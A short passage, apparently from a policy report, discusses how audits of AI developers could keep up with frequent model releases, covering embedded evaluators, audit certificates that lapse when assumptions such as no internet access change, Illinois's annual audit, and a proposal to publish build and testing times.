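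Embedded evaluators can keep up with frequent releases better because they are already at the company and know its systems. Even a quarterly report could cover six or seven releases at that pace, so the evaluators would also need to investigate major changes as they happened. Brundage and colleagues also propose that an audit's conclusions expire when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For instance, a certificate might cover a model only while it had no internet access, and lapse when the company connected it.

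Illinois's annual audit is better suited to checking things that change slowly, such as who can stop a release and whether staff act on alarms. A single hearing on testing standards for the whole industry would also work even when developers release models often.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a less demanding measure that a developer could adopt immediately. The developer would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one. If building took two weeks and checking took six, the public would know that the company was either releasing models before anyone had finished checking them or checking several at once.
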